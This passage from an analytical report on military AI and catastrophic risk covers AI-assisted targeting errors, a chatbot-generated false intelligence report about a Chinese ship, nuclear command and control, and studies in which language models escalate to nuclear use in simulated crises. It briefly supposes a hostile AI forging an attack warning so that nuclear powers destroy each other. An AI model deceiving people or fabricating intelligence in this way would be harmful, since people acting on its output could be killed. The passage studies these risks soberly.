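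A wrongful strike could do far more damage if it set off a larger war. The United States and Iran were already at war when the missiles hit Minab, and none of these accounts links the strike to another state joining the war. A similar mistake in a confrontation with a nuclear power would be more dangerous. A false report about a Chinese ship during the same war came closer to that situation.

Military use of AI clearly adds a risk that civilian use would not, because only armed forces draw up lists of people and buildings to bomb. It is harder to say what AI adds to war. In August 2021, before the Pentagon had made Maven a cornerstone of its operations, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. AI's clearest effect in the later wars is faster targeting, which lets an army make the same kind of mistake many more times in a week.

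### The habit of approving

For these wars to affect long-run risk, the practice would have to spread. One proposal is that people who get used to approving a machine's output will do the same when much more is at stake, such as when a machine warns of a nuclear attack.

Lavender is weaker evidence of automation bias than it first appears. The officers checked too little, as that bias would predict. But they said the army had told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order, and they knew that about one target in ten was wrong. That looks more like a policy of accepting errors than misplaced trust. If so, training officers to be more sceptical would have changed little unless the army also changed its orders.

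The officers also checked more important targets more carefully. One said it was worth spending an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. If people generally behave like this, a habit of quickly approving minor decisions would not necessarily carry over to the most serious ones.

The Minab strike, by contrast, was part of a planned opening attack, and a former senior intelligence official told reporters that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the check on the underlying intelligence on such a day. If the officials' account is right, some staff nevertheless assumed that the software would catch what they had missed, which is closer to automation bias in the usual sense. But this is one case, and the evidence for it is unpublished.

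The Lavender officers said they checked the system's output for mistakes at first, but stopped after it had been right most of the time. This should worry people outside the armed forces too. Dropping the checks is a reasonable way to save effort when errors are frequent and small, because mistakes soon show up, but it is a bad way to supervise a system that is right for years and then makes one disastrous mistake. The two wars support the view that this habit can form quickly, within weeks in the Israeli case, but they give no direct evidence that it spreads to other institutions.

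### Removing checks under time pressure

The other proposed link is precedent. Once a state drops a human check to save time, officials may find it easier to drop the next one, and rival states may feel they have to follow.

In both wars, commanders shortened or bypassed checks when they wanted targets quickly. The officers in Gaza described pressure from their superiors, and the American timetable came from an order for an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm teams were a political choice he made before the war. Neither Hamas nor Iran was using better targeting software to push its opponent to decide faster, so these cases are poor evidence that competition between AI-equipped states forces people out of decisions. They do suggest that this can happen without such competition, and a fight against an equally fast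 opponent would presumably add to the pressure. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, already praises AI for letting leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

Checks can also be restored after they are removed. The Biden administration built up the civilian-harm teams after the Kabul strike, and Hegseth later dismantled most of them. Since Minab, Palantir has added its automatic review, and Central Command has held a symposium on reducing civilian harm. These events don't establish whether removing a check in one war makes the next removal more likely. The precedent argument is plausible, but the practice would affect the risk of catastrophe only if it spread to nuclear forces or the development of advanced AI, and neither war provides evidence of that.

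The aftermath of Minab bears more directly on Wentworth's question of whether governments respond usefully to problems they see. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The software had a new function within months, which is a useful response if it works. But almost nine months after the strike, the government had not publicly explained the strike. Other armed forces with similar tools therefore could not learn from the findings, and outsiders could not judge whether the new function addresses what went wrong.

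## The false report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to stop a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, and the error came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Nobody was hurt, but unlike the strike on Minab, this mistake could have brought a second nuclear power into the fighting.

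### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

An analyst in a US special operations command was looking at intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

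Four sources said the military planned to intercept the ship, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's (2026) account of CNN's story. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked into the report more closely, learned that the analyst had used AI and found the error.

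A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a guess about what China would have done. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot mistook ordinary cargo for something sinister or confused one sensitive material with another.

Other outlets retold the story less carefully. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* described the possible war as World War III. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* said a special operations analyst found the error, whereas the other accounts say officials found it when they examined the report after it had gone out. The Jerusalem Post's version is more reassuring, because false reports would rarely reach commanders if analysts reliably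 caught their own mistakes. In the more common version, the report got through and someone happened to look again in time.

### What officials have confirmed

The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning" and remains committed to rigorous verification.

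The published accounts do not name the ship or the analyst, and nobody has established which chatbot was involved. The New Republic notes that the Pentagon has its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, but says it isn't clear whether the analyst used it. A former senior official told CNN that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". If so, the analyst's choice between an internal and a commercial tool would have made little difference to the risk of error, but a good deal of difference to the security of the secret material.

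Within days, three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments, to investigate both this incident and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons also wanted to know about any serious AI targeting failures the government had not disclosed. All three hold posts overseeing intelligence or defence, so they might learn more than reporters can. But their letter cites public reports and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination (a confident false statement by a language model), so it adds no independent confirmation.

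Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, later mentioned the ship in a letter about President Trump's use of chatbots. They requested a closed briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. In October, NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026) still relied on CNN for the facts.

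All the evidence comes from one news organisation and a few unnamed people. Their account of the main events is fairly credible, because they agree on it and the Pentagon has not denied it, but the claim that war was close is much less so.

### The *Yinhe*, 1993

The United States had made a similar mistake before, without AI. In July 1993 it told China that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. These chemicals have civilian uses, but they are also ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied the accusation. American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which spent about three weeks in international waters while the governments argued.

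In late August the ship docked at Dammam in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi and Chinese inspectors searched the cargo with American experts present. By 4 September they had found neither chemical. The American government refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources, all of which had turned out to be wrong.

So intelligence agencies don't need a chatbot to accuse a Chinese ship falsely, and a false accusation can end without anyone firing a shot. The second lesson is less reliable, because other false reports have helped to start or widen wars. In August 1964 the US Navy reported a second North Vietnamese attack on its destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Historians now think the attack never happened, but within days Congress authorised the president to use force in the region. In 2003 the American government used wrong intelligence about Iraq's weapons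 to justify an invasion. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, which may partly explain why the US was willing to fight.

During the *Yinhe* affair in 1993, China could do little about American warships so far from its own coast. It now has the world's largest navy by number of ships and a base in Djibouti, within reach of the Gulf.

### What AI added

Speed is the most obvious candidate. One of CNN's sources said AI lets people "get to a bad idea faster". About six weeks passed between the first American complaint about the *Yinhe* and the end of the inspection, and China used that time to deny the charge and negotiate a search. In 2026, aircraft took off before officials had properly examined the report, and none of the accounts mentions any contact with China.

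But the war may explain the hurry better than the chatbot does. The United States was fighting Iran over its nuclear programme, so commanders would have wanted to act quickly on a report of nuclear components even if no chatbot had been involved. Nobody has published how long the analyst took, or how long the same work would have taken without the chatbot.

There is better evidence that AI made the claim look trustworthy. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard report as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. They had some reason to, because an analyst who writes such a report by hand has to go through the sources and decide how sure to be about each claim. Software can now produce the same document without that work, and readers who haven't been told will trust it as much as before.

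Mixing sources could have made this worse. When public information and a secret intercept seem to agree, a reader will naturally take each as support for the other. If a chatbot has connected them wrongly, the agreement isn't real, and the reader would have to check the originals to notice. This is plausible, but it isn't clear from the published accounts which part of the material the chatbot got wrong. In 1993, too, several sources seemed to agree and were all mistaken.

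It is harder to say whether AI led to fewer checks. American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that analysts feel pressure to deliver intelligence faster, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. Such trust would be automation bias, but these are general impressions. It isn't known whether a supervisor reviewed this report before it went out, or was supposed to.

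One check did work in 2026, as officials found the error before anyone boarded the ship. This was slightly better than in 1993, when the United States confronted China and learned the truth only from the inspection that followed.

How often such errors happen matters more than whether a chatbot did worse than an analyst in one case. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, a source said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community since these systems spread through the government. Nobody has published a count or said how many led to military preparations.

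### From a boarding to a nuclear war

Officials stopped the 2026 operation before any of the following steps occurred. There is some historical evidence for the early steps and hardly any for the last two.

1. **American troops board the ship.** This is quite easy to imagine. In November 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, a US special operations team boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized military-related goods on their way from China to Iran. No clash between the two countries followed.

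2. **Chinese citizens die.** American forces have killed Chinese citizens by mistake before. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, after the CIA had confused the building with a Yugoslav military office. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died when his jet collided with an American surveillance plane. Both crises ended through diplomacy.

3. **China responds with force and the fighting spreads.** China and the United States fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China had no nuclear weapons then. Nuclear-armed states have also fought directly, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999. Those conflicts stayed limited.

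4. **One side uses a nuclear weapon.** No state has ever done this to another nuclear-armed state. One of the closest calls came in 1962, when the US Navy was stopping ships on their way to Cuba. It dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it.

5. **The war kills at least a million people across several regions.** This has no precedent. A single weapon used at sea would kill far fewer, so the exchange would have to grow.

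The record is somewhat reassuring, because the deaths in 1999 and 2001 did not lead to fighting. But two crises are very few to generalise from, and only the embassy bombing happened while the United States was already at war, with Yugoslavia.

AI could still matter if its unreliable reports made mistaken boardings more frequent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mistaken boarding has a 1 in 5 chance of killing someone, a death has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to serious fighting, and serious fighting has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a nuclear war on the scale of a global catastrophe. One such boarding per decade then carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of catastrophe, or 0.05 per cent. If unreliable reports lead to one every year, the risk over the decade rises to about 0.5 per cent.

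In this example AI adds to the danger only by producing more false alarms, and each later step is as unlikely as before. AI could also make the later steps more likely, for instance if both navies relied on hasty AI reports during a clash and had less time to discover that one was wrong. The ship incident provides no evidence about that, because it ended before China had to respond. Civilian chatbots make the same kind of error, but their users can't send armed troops to board a ship, so military use adds a risk of its own.

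### Whether superintelligence is a distraction

Sam Biddle, a technology reporter at The Intercept, argued in September 2026 that the real danger of AI is errors like this one, not superintelligence. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender took the same position in The Guardian that autumn. According to Ynet, CNN similarly contrasted people acting on false information from AI with technology executives' warnings about AI going out of control. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* made the more cautious claim that military action driven by hallucinations may be "the more immediate danger".

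Gebru and Bender have held this view for years. In 2023 they and two colleagues answered an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds, when the harm came from companies and people already using automated systems. They also thought such warnings exaggerate what the products can do. That exaggeration could itself be dangerous in a military setting, because an officer who has heard that AI will soon outthink humanity may be slower to doubt its report about a cargo.

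The ship incident fits this argument well. It took only an unreliable chatbot and people who trusted its answer, not a superintelligence. A rule that analysts must label AI-written text and compare it with the original intelligence might have helped, but research on how to control a hostile superintelligence would not have.

But this case involves both the present errors and the risk of future catastrophe that the argument contrasts. The cancelled boarding is alarming mainly because going ahead with it might have led to war between two nuclear powers. Anyone who wants to prevent disasters on that scale has a reason to care about verification in intelligence work, whatever they think of superintelligence.

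The incident also can't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. A chatbot's misreading of a cargo in 2026 is weak evidence about much more capable systems, and a real danger today doesn't rule out a later one. The two groups should find the same facts worrying. Officials told CNN that the United States had to adopt AI quickly to avoid falling behind China, and a product of that haste then nearly caused a confrontation with China. Someone who fears an AI takeover might reasonably ask whether the same officials would check a more powerful system any more carefully.

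Biddle, Gebru and Bender could accept all this and still say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants in total read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants generally worried much more about the immediate harms.

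This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and that worrying about extinction leaves less for present harms. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the experiments measured only what people said after reading headlines. Legislators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so either might neglect present harms even if the public doesn't. The experiments also didn't deal specifically with military AI.

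CNN published the ship story while technology executives were loudly warning about AI getting out of control, and senators demanded an investigation within days. In China, Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University on the risks of putting speed before verification. Later that month the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though nobody has shown that the ship story was connected to it. The warnings about superintelligence evidently did not keep the story from getting attention, and may have helped it by getting politicians to follow AI beforehand.

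## AI near nuclear weapons

When officials caught the false report about a Chinese ship, several more crises would still have had to follow before it led to nuclear war. A false warning of a nuclear attack could lead there much more directly, because it could put a head of state under pressure to launch within minutes. This is the shortest route from military AI to a global catastrophe, and people disagree about whether AI would make such mistakes more or less common.

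### From a satellite to a launch order

Maas and colleagues define nuclear command, control and communications as the people and the warning, communication and weapon systems involved in ordering nuclear strikes, carrying them out and preventing unauthorised ones. The details differ between countries and are mostly secret. In a country that watches for incoming missiles, the process works roughly as follows.

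1. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch.
2. Ground radars pick up the missile later, once it has risen above the horizon.
3. Officers at a warning centre compare the two and judge whether the attack is real.
4. Senior commanders brief the country's leader and set out the options.
5. The leader decides. In practically every nuclear-armed state, this authority appears to rest with one person, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020).
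6. Crews of missiles, submarines or bombers receive a coded order, check that it is authentic and fire.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take less than 15. After officers assess the warning and commanders explain the options, the leader may have only a few minutes to decide.

The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, describes the "always/never" paradox of these systems: nuclear forces must always be ready if a leader needs them, but must never be used by mistake. An extra check makes a mistaken launch less likely but also takes time that a country under attack might not have.

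AI could help with any of the six steps, and armed forces already use it close to some of them. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission. He was referring to analysing large streams of data, not ordering a launch, but analysts' conclusions shape what a leader hears in a crisis.

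### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov's computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, but he told his superiors it was a false alarm.

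He had no proof that the alarm was false. He later said that he had expected an American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing, though it was too early for them to show much. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably start and how far to trust a recently installed machine, and neither was in the satellite data. A program that only classified the satellite signal could not have used that knowledge. A modern language model could repeat his argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, because people have retold the story for decades, but the next false alarm may call for a different argument. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack after data from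 a training exercise got into the live system. By Petrov's argument, this attack would have seemed real. American officers found the error by checking the satellites and radars directly.

Petrov's role is easy to exaggerate. He could not launch anything himself, and some specialists on Soviet forces doubt that the leadership would have fired on a satellite warning of five missiles without confirmation from radar. But if he had reported the warning as a real attack, frightened leaders would have had only a few minutes to find the mistake. The outcome was also partly luck, since another officer might have followed the procedure and passed the alarm on.

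### Six ways AI could raise the danger

Maas and colleagues set out six ways in which AI in, around or against nuclear forces could make nuclear use more likely.

1. A state could let software order a launch, or let it choose the targets after a human order without anyone checking them. The Soviet Union came close to this with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal almost automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, although a few human operators remained. If software makes the decision, a false alarm has fewer people to get past.

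2. AI could speed up a conflict and leave leaders less time to think. The AI doesn't even have to work. A government that merely believes its enemy can act faster may hurry its own decisions.

3. AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as a vehicle that carries warheads. Kimball warns that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, which would give an error in ordinary military software a shorter path to nuclear weapons.

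4. AI could fill the information around a crisis with convincing falsehoods. A third country or a terrorist group might forge evidence to set two nuclear powers against each other. Even without forgery, leaders who can't agree on what has happened will find it harder to calm things down.

5. Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems. They might disable a system or falsify its data. A state might also mistake an attack on its conventional systems for an attempt to disarm its nuclear forces, particularly if the two share computers. The overall effect depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, which Maas and colleagues leave open.

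6. AI could make a first strike look more likely to succeed. If cheap naval drones could follow an enemy's missile submarines, a government might hope to destroy them before they fired. The enemy would then have a reason to launch early or to build more weapons. Drones that were only there to watch could cause the same fear.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and Maas and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of them is. Perimeter shows that a state has been willing to automate most of a launch, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think such a system might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation is also strategically tempting because, as experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest, a nuclear threat may be more believable when it is backed by an automated system, since a leader can't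 easily back down.

Human control helps with some of these dangers more than others. A careful officer may recognise a false alarm or a forged report. But if AI made a first strike feasible, a leader with accurate information and plenty of time might still decide to launch one.

### How many people a nuclear war would kill

A single modern nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and war plans have involved thousands of them. Maas and colleagues report that a 1955 American plan would have killed an estimated 60 million people in the Soviet Union. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war planning, later described projections of up to 600 million casualties worldwide, about a fifth of everyone then alive. The projections included people in neutral and allied countries downwind of the explosions.

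Those plans left out the climate. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues publicised the theory of nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, reducing temperatures and rainfall, and harvests would fail far from the war. The Reagan administration said in 1985 that it had "very little confidence" in its ability to predict the size of the effect. Some officials took the idea more seriously in private, and one wrote that the government ought to be embarrassed not to have thought of the smoke.

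Later research suggests that a fairly small nuclear war might be enough. The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues argue that 100 nuclear bombs dropped on cities and industrial areas would produce enough smoke to cripple agriculture worldwide. By one estimate that Maas and colleagues cite, corn and wheat production in the United States and China would fall by about 20 to 40 per cent in the first five years, and up to two billion people would be at risk of starvation. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, most of them from hunger.

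Other scientists dispute these figures. The result depends on how much of each city burns, how much soot the fires make and how high it rises. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cool the climate much. Nobody can test these estimates directly. The number of deaths would also depend on whether countries shared food or hoarded it.

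The dispute matters little for a war between the United States and Russia, which could easily kill more than a million people across several regions with or without a nuclear winter. But it could determine whether a smaller war counts as a global catastrophe. If a war between India and Pakistan killed 20 million people in South Asia but hardly changed the climate, it might not meet the geographic part of the definition used here, though it clearly would if harvests failed worldwide.

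### Language models in simulated crises

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested what language models do when they play national leaders. Each simulation had eight invented countries, all controlled by the same model, and the researchers tested five models this way. Most models escalated. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden, and the researchers could not predict it. All five models are now old, so the study is mainly useful as history.

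*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed experiment at King's College London, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were paired to play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action. The options ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a player's action with a more violent one.

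In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or put its forces on alert. In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland or went further.

Nine games had no stated deadline, and twelve did. The wins below leave out the games that models played against themselves.

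| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won most of its games. It escalated sharply near the end, after its opponents had learned to predict restraint.

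All three cases of all-out nuclear war came in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. GPT-5.2 reached it in the other two because the accident rule escalated an action that was already extreme. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

The models also never chose any of the eight available concessions during the tournament. Opponents backed off after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes. In a real crisis, this combination would be very dangerous, because each side would keep raising the pressure on an opponent that doesn't yield.

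The way Payne set up the games may be part of the explanation. Some instructions told a player that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press its advantage. With a deadline, a losing player also has nothing to protect after the final turn, whereas a real leader has to live in the country that remains. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. GPT-5.2 made its most extreme choices in scenarios about a military standoff, the survival of its government or fear of a first strike, where the stakes were high with or without a deadline.

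In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less escalation with a simpler test. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers put different countries in the leading role, varied the wording and asked eight models every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

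GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. Some of it comes from counting games rather than answers. Each of Payne's games involved about 31 decisions. If both players independently chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of their decisions, with each decision independent of the others, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the deadlines, the accidents and playing against an opponent that also escalates.

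The calmer results are not entirely reassuring. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). This may partly reflect real policy differences, as some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

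Neither study shows whether people would have done better. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with language models by giving both the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with details of the scenario. According to Payne, the models also failed to account for meaningful differences between opponents. But the game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts would be slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

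No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which suggests that people are much more restrained than Payne's models, though the comparison is rough. Payne points out that this record may be partly due to luck, since it includes few crises in which leaders faced the kind of pressure he simulated.

The larger problem is that none of these experiments resembles how a state would probably use AI. There is no evidence that any state has let a language model order a launch, and Payne notes that nobody proposes it. A more realistic danger is that a tired official accepts a model's summary of intelligence or the options it drafts. To measure that, researchers would have to give officers the same crisis with and without AI advice and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for such research. Until someone does it, the simulations are good evidence that models give unstable and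 sometimes aggressive advice about nuclear crises, but they only weakly indicate how often that advice would lead to a launch.

### Submarines and better warning

AI near nuclear weapons may be less dangerous than it sounds, partly because nuclear powers don't have to act as quickly as a missile's flight time suggests. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a country with nuclear-armed submarines can still retaliate after a first strike. Its leader can wait to see whether a reported attack is real. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it has little reason to launch on a warning.

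This argument shows that leaders don't have to act quickly, but they still might. The United States and Russia have missile submarines, but both have also kept the option of firing their land-based missiles before an enemy can destroy them. As long as they keep that option, a fast but mistaken warning remains dangerous.

AI might also make submarines easier to find. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Fearon may well be right about the technology, but what a government believes about its submarines also matters. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

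The other reassuring argument is that better software could prevent false alarms. A program trained to recognize sunlight on high clouds might have prevented the one Petrov had to judge. AI could also compare data from satellites, radars and other sources faster than officers can, which would give the leader more time to decide. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train and test the program on simulated ones.

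Whether better warning software makes a country safer depends on how much officers trust it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system produces one serious false alarm per decade and officers catch 99 per cent of such alarms. The chance that they miss one in a given decade is then about 1 per cent. If a new system produces a fifth as many false alarms and officers remain as sceptical as before, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. But if they come to trust the new system and catch only 90 per cent of its false alarms, the chance is 2 per cent, twice what it was with the old system.

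### What governments have promised

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists their statements.

The best-known commitment is the nonbinding pledge that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Russia was not part of it, but said in its report to a 2026 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. India made a similar statement in February 2026, and Pakistan has said it supports the principle.

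Biden and Xi promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a state could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still keep that promise. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. This seems to cover the warning centre as well. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026.

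Even the broader promise doesn't specify how much the person has to do, and an officer who approves a computer's assessment after a few seconds is involved in some sense. The Arms Control Association says there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and as of July 2026 it knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on putting the principle into practice. American law states only that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's decision.

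Diplomacy increased a little in November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, China. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported less specifically that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

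This understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer than the 2024 statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be hard in any case, because the satellites that can count missile silos can't show whether an officer reads the computer's report before signing it.

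Other restraints on nuclear weapons have meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AI in nuclear forces may still be a promising subject for agreement. That is plausible, because no government wants its enemy's software to start a war by mistake.

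Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and campaigns for disarmament, wants more specific rules. He suggests that states physically separate AI used for warning from the systems that launch weapons, and not use AI to select nuclear targets. The separation would prevent a launch with no human decision, but it would do less to stop a person who believes a false warning from launching. He therefore also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, because a leader who doesn't intend to fire within minutes has time to discover that the warning was false.

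### Nuclear risk and takeover risk

On present evidence, military AI is more likely to raise the chance of nuclear war than to lower it, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. Estimates of that chance should take military AI into account. AI could reduce the danger by improving warning of an attack, but armed forces are adopting it faster than governments are agreeing on how to check it.

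The case for changing an estimate of the risk of AI takeover is much weaker, because none of the six dangers requires an AI system with aims of its own. In 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds triggered a warning of a missile attack, which a cautious Soviet lieutenant colonel judged to be a false alarm. A misleading AI summary could cause a similar crisis.

A hostile AI might still exploit nuclear systems, for instance by forging a warning of attack so that two governments destroy each other. This would matter most for an AI too weak to win in other ways, the kind that worries Greenblatt. But a nuclear war would also destroy power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, all of which such an AI would probably still need. Keeping people in the warning centre, a measure against accidental war, would also make this kind of deception harder.

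Rivalry connects the two risks more closely. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for superintelligence could encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and lead developers to neglect safety until they lose control of their systems. They add that a government might fear a sudden and permanent shift in the balance of power. If it believed that a rival was months away from an AI that could neutralise its nuclear weapons, it might consider using them first, so the AI could raise the risk of nuclear war before any army had used it.

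## Drone swarms and autonomous cyber weapons

In the nuclear scenarios, AI misleads or rushes people, and the deaths come from nuclear weapons. Writers on catastrophic risk have proposed two kinds of military AI that might kill a million people across several regions by themselves: swarms of armed drones that pick their own targets, and software agents that break into computer networks and spread without human direction. Drones can kill people directly until they run out of fuel and ammunition, which happens quickly, whereas software can keep spreading for years but can kill people only by damaging something they depend on.

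### The case that swarms are not worth the money

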